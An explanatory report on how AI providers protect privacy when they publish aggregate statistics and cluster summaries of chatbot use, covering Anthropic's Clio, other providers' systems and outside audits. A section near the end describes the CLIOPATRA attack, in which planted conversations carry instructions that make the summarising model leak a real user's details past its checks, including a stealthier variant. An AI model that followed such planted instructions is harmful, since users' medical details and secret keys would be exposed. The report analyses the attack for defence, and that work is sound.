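Under the (1,75) rule, a provider would publish a total of 1,000 queries to which two operators contributed 500 and 490. The smaller operator could then subtract its 490 and estimate the other's figure at 510, which is only 2% too high. The (2,90) rule prevents this, but it also makes the provider withhold a total of 1,100 for which the same subtraction gives an estimate 15% too high. *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p% rule because it measures the error relative to the figure that needs protecting, and a provider should probably use it too.

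Statistical offices keep p secret. Suppose the largest operator sends 680 queries, the second sends 250 and the rest send 70. At p = 10 the total passes, because 70 is more than 10% of 680, which is 68. If the second operator knows that p is 10, it can work out from the published total that the largest sent at most 681, because any higher figure would have failed the test. Raising p does not solve this, because some totals will still only just pass.

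For Anthropic's research releases, by contrast, the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) assumes that an attacker knows everything about the method. That is usually safer, because secrets leak, but it does not work well with the p% rule.

These tests are easy to automate. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes ACRO, a program that checks whether each figure in a table has enough contributors and passes the p% and dominance rules. It can blank out figures that fail.

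### What subtraction reveals

Two totals can each pass every test and still reveal one business's queries when compared. Suppose the provider reports that all its operators sent 4,200 queries about drug licences over 90 days. In a later report for a researcher, it says that operators who joined before this year sent 4,140 of those queries. If operator B is the only drug company that joined this year, a competitor who knows this can subtract the second total from the first and learn that B sent 60. If both reports break the queries down by subject, the competitor also learns what B asked about.

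The two totals may come from different publishers. Webb and colleagues describe this problem with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, American statistics on jobs and pay. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics and the individual states can each publish figures from the same data, and someone could combine a federal release with one state's release to undo the protection for another state. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, so they and Anthropic could create the same problem if each published its own totals.

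Random sampling makes subtraction less reliable. Each study in Anthropic's research programme used its own sample and period, and Anthropic considers combining them an ineffective way to identify people. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed usage over time. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic now samples some conversations every day for the Index, which lets it study daily and hourly patterns. Publishing figures that often would give an attacker many more pairs to compare.

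Readers can also use subtraction to work out withheld figures within a single report. In Anthropic's example, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing "low" frustration and 29% as "medium". The provider has withheld the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can tell that the one remaining conversation belongs there. Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy harm unless it also exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is reasonable for one unknown person among millions of users, but riskier for businesses. Competitors often know which few companies work on a particular drug, and could link a conversation in a withheld "plan refused" category to one of them.

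For counts of businesses, British statisticians prefer to round every figure to a multiple of five in a way that keeps the table's totals consistent. This would hide the single leftover conversation, but not operator B's 60 queries. Each rounded total is normally within four of the true one, so subtracting one total from another would still give a number within eight of 60. Adding random noise as large as an operator's whole contribution would hide it better, but it would also make the totals less accurate.

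### Withholding harmless totals as well

To stop readers from recovering a withheld figure, a provider can use secondary suppression, which means withholding other figures that would be harmless on their own. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of an industry that produced goods worth €56,600 million, split among three subsectors. The statistical office withholds one subsector's figure and publishes the other two, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Anyone can subtract these from the total to get the missing €998 million. If the office also withholds one of the other two figures, readers can recover only the sum of the two missing figures.

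A table with both row and column totals needs more protection. Suppose the 1,000 queries that failed the p% rule came from large companies, and the provider wants to publish a table of all 4,200 queries about drug licences.

| Subject | Small companies | Large companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form of a drug | 400 (withheld) | 1,000 (withheld) | 1,400 |
| New dose | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Import | 500 (withheld) | 800 (withheld) | 1,300 |
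| Total | 1,800 | 2,400 | 4,200 |

If the provider withholds only the 1,000, a reader can recover it by subtracting 400 from 1,400. If the provider withholds the 400 too, the reader can still recover the 1,000 by subtracting 600 and 800 from the 2,400 in the column for large companies. The provider therefore has to withhold two figures in another row. A reader can then calculate only that the first withheld figure lies between 500 and 1,400, which is a wide enough range to protect the largest operator.

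Protecting one figure has meant withholding four of the six in the body of the table. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) notes that choosing which harmless figures to withhold is a difficult optimisation problem. Offices usually try to minimise either the number of these extra figures or their combined size. The provider must also withhold the same figures in every other table that includes them.

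Webb and colleagues report that suppression removes about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. Even so, it protects only against an attacker who uses simple algebra and has no outside information. A provider can withhold fewer figures by merging small categories before it publishes, or by asking an operator that dominates a figure for permission to publish it. It should also use the same categories in every report, since suppression generally does not stop someone from subtracting one table from another to recover a withheld figure.

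### Operators A and B in a totals-only report

Operators A and B each sent 60 queries about inhaled versions of tablet drugs. If no other operator asked about this, the provider withholds the total of 120, because two contributors are too few. It can count the queries in the broader category "new form of a drug", where they are among the 400 from small companies. The provider also withholds the 400 in the table above, so the queries from A and B are included only in the row total of 1,400.

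This protects operator B well, as long as nobody can isolate its queries by subtraction. A competitor learns only that companies ask about new forms of drugs, which it almost certainly knew already. But the report also hides operator A, because a total of 1,400 doesn't show that one company reworded the same plan 60 times. A minimum group size removes whatever a reader could trace to a single operator, including evidence that the operator is evading a rule. The spam network that Tamkin and colleagues found was visible in grouped data because it used many accounts, so a patient company with only one account would probably not show up.

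An overseer could still learn from a different total, the number of operators that sent at least 25 related queries about one rule within 90 days and received mostly refusals. If 4,000 out of 20,000 operators did this, the rule is probably unclear and needs rewriting. If 40 did, the pattern is rare enough to investigate. Both A and B would be among the 40, and the overseer would have to look at individual records to tell them apart.

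## Summarising conversations in groups with a language model

A provider that publishes only totals has to decide beforehand what to count. If nobody creates a category for drug licences, the report will not show that thousands of people ask about them. Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, avoids this problem by having language models sort a sample of conversations into clusters and write a short description of each. Analysts see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster, but not the conversations.

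### One conversation's route through Clio

Suppose an employee of operator B asks Claude a work question from a personal account: "I'm at Brannock Pharma in Galway. Can we sell our Pulmavel tablets as an inhaler under the licence we have?" The table shows what happens to this invented question at each step that Tamkin and colleagues describe, and where each of the four privacy layers acts.

| Step | What exists after it | Privacy layer |
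|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The whole conversation, in a restricted environment | None |
| Facet extraction | "The user's overall request is to find out whether a company may sell a licensed tablet drug as an inhaler" | 1: the model must omit private information |
| Embedding | A list of 768 numbers | None |
| Clustering | Membership of a cluster of 140 conversations about changes to licensed medicines | 2: Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts |
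| Description | "Explain licensing rules for modified medicines", with a two-sentence summary | 3: the model must again omit private information |
| Audit | A privacy score of 5 out of 5, so the cluster stays | 4: a model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information |
| Hierarchy | A place under "Explain medical regulation", itself under "Answer legal questions" | None |

A facet is one question that Clio answers about every conversation in a study. In the 2024 version, a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each conversation and answered in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. Some facets need no free text. A program can count the messages, and the model can name the language or rate from 1 to 5 how harmful the conversation looks. In the example, the first layer removes the company, the city and the brand, but the inhaler plan remains because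 it answers the question.

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio embeds the short answers, not the conversations, and sorts them with k-means. This standard method places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. It is trying to make this sum small:

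Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. K-means leaves nothing out, so a conversation unlike any other still joins whichever cluster is nearest. A larger k gives narrower clusters, more of which fall below the minimum size. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help someone work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming a cluster of its own.

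A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote the descriptions. For each cluster, it received 50 random answers from inside and the 50 nearest answers from outside, so that it could name what sets the cluster apart. This step removes operator B's plan if the other 139 conversations are about something else. If most of them also concern inhalers, the description will probably mention inhalers.

A large study can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also arranges them in levels. It embeds the cluster names, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and prompts the model to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a parent category, and renames each parent based on the clusters assigned to it. With L levels, each level has (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the one below, where n_base and n_top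 are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top levels. For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle.

Clio summarises each conversation separately, so it is poorly suited to recognising a series of related ones. If someone at operator A sent its 60 rewordings as separate chats from one account, Clio would reduce each to a harmless sentence about licences and put most of them in the same cluster as operator B's questions. If the chats were odd enough to form their own cluster, Clio would remove it for falling below the minimum number of accounts.

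### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic's main test of Clio's accuracy used conversations with known subjects. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower subjects and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

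On a second set of 19,488 conversations about unethical or dangerous subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Some of the 18 categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Claude was also evasive about the material, which made both the test conversations and the sorting worse.

These scores probably overstate the system's accuracy, because Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, and each was written to fit a single category. Checks on real conversations are more informative. Staff read 200 of them, half of which safety software had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model omitted some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. An employee of operator B who asked ten routine questions and one awkward one might therefore appear in the results only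 for the awkward one.

Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. That hardly affects a study of how many people use Claude for coding, but it matters if an overseer treats a conversation's presence in a suspicious cluster as evidence against an account. Tamkin and colleagues therefore advise against automatic penalties.

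Running Clio is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens. Extracting facets accounts for $45.00 of that, describing clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. The expensive model never reads a full conversation. At that rate, processing the 1.2 million requests in a 90-day log of 20,000 operators would cost about $590 if they were of similar length.

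### What the privacy audit measured

To test the privacy layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They accepted scores of 3 or higher, where a 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which fell to about 1.5% after the first layer. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000 for the same test.

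The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. But the audit tested only ordinary conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later tested an attack that plants conversations to defeat the layers.

The scale also measures whether a text identifies someone, which is only part of what operator B needs. A description that mentions inhaled versions of tablet drugs would probably score 4 or 5, even though a competitor might recognise whose plan it is.

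The summaries of individual conversations need protection too. If 1.5% of them contain private information, a study of a million conversations would produce about 15,000 such summaries. Analysts never see the individual summaries, but while they exist they form a second, shorter log that someone might steal or a court might demand. Deleting them once the clusters are final would remove that risk.

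### Fixed labels instead of free text

A provider can avoid written descriptions by making the model choose from a list of labels, as OpenAI did for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The company sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and picked one message from each, but no researcher read any messages. Its Privacy Filter tool removed personal details, and then five classifiers sorted the messages. Each classifier was a language model given written definitions of its labels and part of the earlier conversation for context.

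This design measures change well because the labels mean the same thing every month. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Other researchers can build on such figures. For example, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a public series of ChatGPT message shares from July 2024 to June 2026.

But fixed labels cover only the uses their designers thought of. "Seeking Information", one of OpenAI's three most common topics, can include interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chats with the same title as OpenAI's. It applied OpenAI's labels to chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to compare the results with OpenAI's. It then clustered the same chats into roughly 50 topics per country to find local uses that the labels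 obscured.

Operator B's inhaler question would probably be labelled "work" and "Seeking Information", which would not reveal the plan. Operator A's rewordings would get the same labels. An overseer could add a label for "asks again after a refusal", but someone would have to think of it first, and the label would also apply to honest users who want clarification.

Rare labels can still expose people. Annamalai and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's classifiers have as many as 333 labels, so an unusual conversation may stand out by its label alone. A minimum group size reduces this risk. To compare how people in different jobs use ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers used a "data clean room", an environment that runs only approved queries. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* explains that the clean room returned results only for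 groups of at least 100 users.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, gave its researchers even less access to the text. For *State of AI* (2026), software inside OpenRouter sent prompts to a Google tool that returns categories such as "Programming" or "Roleplaying Games", each with a confidence score. The researchers received the categories but had no access to the prompts or answers. Users had agreed to this analysis in return for a discount. Their consent was therefore clearer than in most studies, but the sample may leave out the businesses with the most to hide.

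### Microsoft's and Google's systems

Microsoft combined the two approaches in *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026. A model first assigned each conversation to one of 12 categories of health request, and the researchers compared its choices with those of human experts. A model then grouped the conversations in each category into topics. The fixed categories give reliable counts, and the topics can reveal something unexpected within them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) adapted the categories to sort ChatGPT conversations from four countries.

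The topic names carry the same risk as Clio's descriptions. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, the company de-identifies all conversations at source and no human reads them as part of the process. Annamalai and colleagues add that a model writes summaries that should not repeat the user's own words, but they could not find out how Microsoft enforces this. If Microsoft relies on an instruction to the model, as Clio does in its first and third layers, the protection depends on the model following that instruction every time.

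Google's ATLAS (2026) maps the use of Gemini, its AI assistant, across the economy. According to Annamalai and colleagues, ATLAS first removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, then summarises each conversation in two steps, keeping only what it needs to assign categories. They could not tell whether the summaries are free text or fixed labels. Free text could reveal a business's unannounced product, since none of the removed items they list would cover it.

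| System | What it produces | What it can discover | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Written descriptions of clusters, with counts | Unexpected uses shared by enough accounts | Any detail that gets into a description |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Counts for fixed labels | The size and growth of known uses | Conversations with rare labels or combinations of labels |
| Microsoft's health study | Counts for 12 fixed categories, with model-made topics inside them | Known health uses and unexpected topics among them | Details in topic names |
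| Google's ATLAS | Categories of economic use | Which kinds of work people do with Gemini | Conversations in rare categories, and more if the summaries are free text |

Combining labels with written descriptions looks most useful for an overseer, who can use the labels to measure how common something is and the descriptions to find what the labels have missed. Anthropic now recommends that researchers who use its system divide the work the same way, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and a difference in size between two clusters may be due to chance.

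### Outside researchers put their own questions

Until 2026, the providers that ran these systems also chose which questions to study. That spring, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude use: a Stanford University language technology laboratory, an Oxford University laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May.

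The researchers never saw the Claude conversations or ran the system. Each group wrote its own questions, called facets, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them for the system. The group then tested them on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where it could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions before the run on Claude data, and its staff read every cluster description before passing it to the researchers. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and material that could help people break its rules.

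The studies covered topics that a provider might not have chosen to measure. Stanford found that in more than half of the conversations, users handed Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Advisory queries like operator B's are therefore a normal use of the model, and an overseer should expect many of them. Oxford's early results link refusals and disagreement from Claude to pushback from users, so persistence after a refusal is also only weak evidence of evasion.

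Anthropic altered or withheld a small share of the open-ended clusters:

| Study | Share of clusters altered or withheld | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Of the clusters about misuse, Anthropic held back only those on bypassing its safeguards, and it told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the results most relevant to studying evasive querying. In Stanford's data, the affected clusters were also more than twice the average size, so counting clusters understates how much is missing. A regulator would need separate, confidential access to that material.

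The pilot also showed that such a programme runs slowly. It began in February, and by the August announcement only Stanford had a full write-up ready. Anthropic described the work as resource-intensive and has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

### When nobody can check the answers

The percentages for Oxford's clusters exclude one facet, which Anthropic withheld completely. Anthropic's staff strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. A researcher with access to the conversations could have settled the matter by reading a few dozen of them. The problem is harder to detect from the clusters alone, because a badly worded question can produce tidy clusters that look much like good ones.

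Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks and comparing the results. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing on WildChat was only a partial substitute, because its conversations lean towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data.

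A common mistake is to force the model to answer. In Anthropic's example, a facet asks about each user's attitude to running. A model that has to answer may classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is done sitting down. An overseer who asked "Which rule is this user trying to get round?" would make the same mistake with higher stakes, because the model would name a rule for operator B as readily as for operator A. The question needs an explicit "none" option.

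Clio also instructs its language model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps safety staff find problems but exaggerates them in a research report. Anthropic warns that a description can turn legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". The published accuracy figures come from facets about the subject of a conversation. Anthropic did not validate facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions, so a facet that judges whether a user is being evasive would need its own test.

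Conversations that cover several topics cause a further problem because each can join only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations are of this kind. If an employee discusses a holiday, a spreadsheet and a licence in one chat, the licence question may not appear in the results.

People could catch many of these errors by reading a small sample of conversations. Anthropic already lets a small number of employees read conversations for limited purposes, such as auditing its safety systems, and the original accuracy tests depended on staff reading 200 of them. If a few authorised people checked a random 200 answers for each new facet, and a tenth were wrong, they could estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. This would expose 200 conversations out of 250,000, which seems justified for a facet that might lead to enforcement. For facets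 about business use, volunteers could donate realistic conversations, so nobody would need to open a customer's records.

### The missing business customers

Most of this evidence comes from consumers. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, as do the three 2026 studies. OpenAI's paper excludes its business and education plans. Microsoft's health study excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, according to *Chatbot Health Use Reveals Personal and Practical Needs*.

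Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work, also began with consumers. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Clio to match more than four million Claude.ai conversations to the tasks of different occupations. A later report gives totals for API customers, but these are not evidence of whether written cluster descriptions would keep a business's plans secret.

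Results will probably be worse for businesses, because an operator's software may send the same instructions with thousands of requests. A single company could then fill a cluster, and its wording could shape the description. Before using such a system on API traffic, a provider should set its minimums by operator and repeat the privacy audit with a scale that covers product plans as well as identities.

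Anthropic already runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations. For these, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit to find small groups of offenders. According to its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can trace these results back to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised people may see them. Trusted organisations with zero-data-retention agreements are exempt. For other operators, confidentiality in these investigations depends mainly on who has access and what rules they follow.

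## How well summary systems protect privacy under attack and audit

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy layers on ordinary conversations from users who were not trying to defeat them. In 2026, two outside teams tested the system under more hostile conditions. Researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google built their own copy of Clio, planted conversations in it and extracted secrets from other chats. A laboratory at Imperial College London spent two weeks searching summaries of real Claude use and could not identify any users. These results are compatible because the Imperial team worked from finished summaries and planted no conversations.

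### How planted conversations expose a real one

Clio drops any cluster below a minimum size so that each description covers many people. CLIOPATRA, the attack by Annamalai and colleagues, gets around this with fake conversations. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations that resemble what he expects his target to have written. Clio then describes the cluster if the target's conversation joins it and drops the cluster otherwise. Any description that appears is therefore probably based on 49 fake conversations and one real person's.

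In *Research highlight* (2026), privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls this a new take on an old attack. Researchers have known for decades that an attacker can defeat k-anonymity by adding records of his own. The new step is to plant instructions for the language model in those records. Without them, the model would probably describe what the 50 conversations have in common, which is material the attacker wrote himself. The instructions survive the first round of summarising and lead the model to include details from the one real conversation. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for facts he already knew about the target and finds the one he didn't know alongside them.

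CLIOPATRA exploits the fact that Clio's privacy guarantee depends on how its language models behave. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *Urania* that this dependence makes the guarantee hard to formalise.

The attacker needs a few accounts, some facts about the target and a good estimate of the minimum cluster size. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the attacker could infer the minimum, since the smallest cluster in Clio's published display had 51 conversations. The attacker also needs to see the cluster descriptions, so if the provider shows them only to its staff, an employee would have to pass them on.

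### What the attack recovered

Annamalai and colleagues had Claude write 100 medical chats based on invented patients, each mentioning an age, a gender, some symptoms and a disease. They mixed these targets with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection, set the minimum cluster size at 50, and attacked each target in turn. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 diseases to choose from. They did not attack Anthropic's own system or any real user.

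The experiments covered four model families. In the Claude version, Haiku 3 summarised the chats and Sonnet 4.5 described the clusters. Newer models might resist planted instructions better or follow them more faithfully.

Much of the exposure happened before the attack began. Haiku 3's short summaries included the patient's disease in 49% of cases and the gender in 53%, despite the instruction to omit personal information. The disease was often the main topic of the chat, so a useful summary could hardly omit it. The planted conversations can extract only the information that these summaries contain.

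There were 100 targets, so each figure in the table is both a count and a percentage.

| Models running Clio | Targets that joined the planted chats | Right, searching for disease names and guessing if none appears | Right, using a language model to read the descriptions | Answers when the attacker may decline to guess | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89 | 71 | 81 | 65 | 64 |
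| Gemma 3 | 46 | 37 | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| LLaMA 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude | 43 | 34 | 39 | 17 | 17 |

Someone who never saw Clio's output could name the right disease for 22 of the 100 patients from age, gender and symptom alone. The 39% success rate against Claude models includes such guesses. The paper's other headline figure, "up to 65%", is the share of targets for which the more cautious attacker gave an answer when Clio ran on Qwen; 64 of those 65 answers (98.4%) were right. Against Claude models, this attacker answered for only 17 targets and was right every time.

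Against Claude, the 34 in the table consists of 17 certain answers and about 17 lucky guesses among the other 83 patients. The certain answers matter most, because an attacker who knows an answer is right can act on it. With only 100 targets, the 17% rate of certain answers is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%.

A second test used data that more closely resembled a business secret. Each of 100 chats asked for help building an app for a named company and included a random 24-character key, the kind of password that one program uses to access another. The attacker knew the company and the type of app but could not have guessed the key. With Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys. In the other 44 chats, the first summary had left the key out. The chats asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made the model more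 likely to copy it. Real requests may not ask for this, so the recovery rate could be lower for ordinary coding traffic.

### What changes in a larger sample

The attack weakens as the number of real conversations grows, because the target's chat could fall into more clusters. Annamalai and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew five symptoms. Against Claude models, the attacker could give an answer for 26 targets among 1,000 background chats, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. Both answers at the largest size were correct. The researchers argue that two certain disclosures are still a serious breach. The usual standard in privacy research supports this view, because it requires a system to protect its unluckiest users as well as its average ones.

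If the decline continued at the same rate, about one target in 100 would still be exposed in a sample of 250,000, the size of the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies. Nobody has tested this.

An attacker's real chance of success is lower than in the test at 100,000, which assumed that the sample included the target's conversation and all the planted ones. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations while a study is collecting data, and the provider samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to submit about 19,600. The target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being included, which the attacker could not improve.

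A company that keeps asking about a long project is more exposed than a patient who asks once, because each conversation is another chance to be sampled. If operator B's staff asked their 60 questions in separate conversations from personal accounts, there would be a 14% chance that at least one ended up in the sample.

An attacker also cannot control exactly how many of his conversations get through. If he submits too many, they crowd out the target, because the model that describes a cluster is given only 50 summaries from it. Annamalai and colleagues planted 1,000 chats in a sample of 100,000, and 9 of the 100 targets joined them when Clio used Claude models. Each of those targets would have about a 5% chance of being among the 50 summaries, so the model would be given the summary of roughly one target in 220. The test measured only which chats joined the cluster, not whether the disease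 then appeared in the description.

### Why the privacy checker flagged nothing

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's last automated layer, the model that scores descriptions for privacy, out of the main tests. They tested it separately on 163 clusters from all four model families, each of which had revealed a target's disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the best score, 5 out of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker for every family made no difference.

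The checker failed because it tests only whether a description would identify someone. "A 47-year-old man with lung cancer" identifies nobody to a reader who knows nothing else, but the attacker already knows whom he is looking for and wants only to learn the disease. A stronger model applying the same test will make the same mistake.

A better check would compare the description with the summaries behind it. If a disease or a key appears in the description but in only one of the 50 summaries, the provider can remove it. This would make the attack much harder, because the attacker would have to make the detail look common by planting it himself, without yet knowing what it is. He could try all 47 diseases, but not every possible 24-character key.

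People might notice what the automated checker misses, and Anthropic's staff read every description before releasing it to researchers. Annamalai and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version that varies the wording of the planted chats and makes the descriptions look like ordinary requests on another subject. Against Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the number of targets for which the attacker could answer fell only from 26 to 25. They measured stealth by counting these details and did not show the descriptions to human reviewers, so it is uncertain how many a careful reader would catch.

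They also sketch how planting might work against other companies' systems, but have not tested it. OpenAI's fixed labels would stop a planted instruction from making the system write out a secret. But an attacker with 99 accounts could bring a group containing one real user up to OpenAI's minimum of 100.

### Summaries that quote people's words

A summary system can also leak private information without any attacker if it copies what people wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by hiding invented email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and unusual phrases as markers in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained markers, and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it.

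Markers appeared in the summaries of 50 of those 52 clusters (96%), but only 51 of the 1,835 markers leaked (less than 3%). Nearly every summary exposed about one conversation, so a provider that reported only the percentage of markers leaked would make the system look much safer than it is.

Mehta then combined a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster with a program that deletes any text matching a known pattern, such as an email address. No markers leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but judging by the counts, deletion probably prevented most of the leaks. Even if all 22 missing clusters had leaked markers, at least 28 of the remaining 32 would have leaked them without deletion, provided both runs formed the same clusters.

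The deletion program had an advantage because some of its patterns were written to match the markers. It would not recognise operator B's inhaler plan, which has no fixed format. *CanaryBench* is also weak evidence about Clio, because Mehta counted only exact copies and Clio's model describes clusters in its own words. The benchmark is more useful as a routine check. A provider could hide markers in a test sample before each release and hold back the results if any markers appeared in the output.

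### What Anthropic counts as a privacy failure

Before Anthropic shared the results of the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies, it wrote a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want and what he can do. Anthropic lists four harms:

- **Identity linkage:** showing that a named person used Claude to discuss, for example, their bankruptcy.
- **Attribute disclosure:** working out that a particular person has a serious illness, even if no description mentions it.
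- **Small-group disclosure:** learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation.
- **Organisational disclosure:** finding a recognisable company's unannounced product plans.

The last item covers operator B's inhaler. Anthropic treats disclosing it as a breach of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy, but still counts it as a failure. A description can also fail if it lets an attacker narrow the possibilities to a few real candidates and the fact is sensitive. A description that mentioned an inhaled version of a drug sold by only two companies should therefore fail.

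Anthropic assumes an attacker who is a competent outsider with public records, the most capable AI models and full knowledge of the method. The attacker works only from published results. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, but left them out because it judged the risk too small.

### The Imperial College London audit

Anthropic gave the threat model and the cluster descriptions to auditors at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab (formerly the Computational Privacy Group). They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available. According to Anthropic, they could not re-identify anyone or find any other violation of the threat model.

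They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the tool and the auditors could not connect any person or organisation to it. But a business could be exposed in the same way if a description included the distinctive name of a function in its private tool, which a former employee might recognise. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, because many unrelated users would need to have the tool and the studies left out business accounts.

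The audit is good evidence that grouping protects people from an outsider who only reads the results. Individual transcripts offer much less protection, even with identifying details removed, as Li showed with scientists' interviews. *AgentDoxx* (2026) gave a model with web search all 1,250 interviews in the same Anthropic collection, and the model's answers pointed to 61 named people and three organisations before any verification. The Imperial team, which could use similar tools on the cluster descriptions, identified nobody.

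The Imperial team's audit had no known targets, however, so its failure to find anyone does not give a success rate. In the CLIOPATRA tests, Annamalai and colleagues knew each patient's disease and could count how often the attacker found it. Anthropic also revised the threat model after the auditors had used it and did not say what changed, so it is unclear whether the auditors were asked to look for company plans as well as people.

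Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the auditors' linking method on future releases. A higher minimum would also require an attacker to plant more conversations. In the example with 100 million conversations, raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would increase the number planted from about 19,600 to about 200,000.

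### Whether anyone would plant conversations

Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible, but that the difficulty far outweighs the reward. It publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

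Sampling is the best of these arguments. The others have weaknesses:

- **Timing:** an attacker can plant a few conversations every day if he does not know the dates, and Anthropic already samples daily for its Economic Index.
- **The question:** many studies ask what the user wanted, which is the question that CLIOPATRA targets. A study of users' moods would be harder to attack.
- **Automated review:** the checker flagged none of the 163 leaking clusters.
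- **Human review:** this may work, but nobody has tested it against the stealthier version.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access to the results gives outsiders a motive to attack, and that audits should assume stronger attackers. Anthropic widened access in August by publishing the exact outputs that the three research groups had received. In March, Desfontaines had allowed that Clio might not need stronger mathematical protection in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, a reason that is now much weaker. He also cited random sampling, which still helps, and Anthropic's presumably sound internal security, which cannot protect results that are already public.

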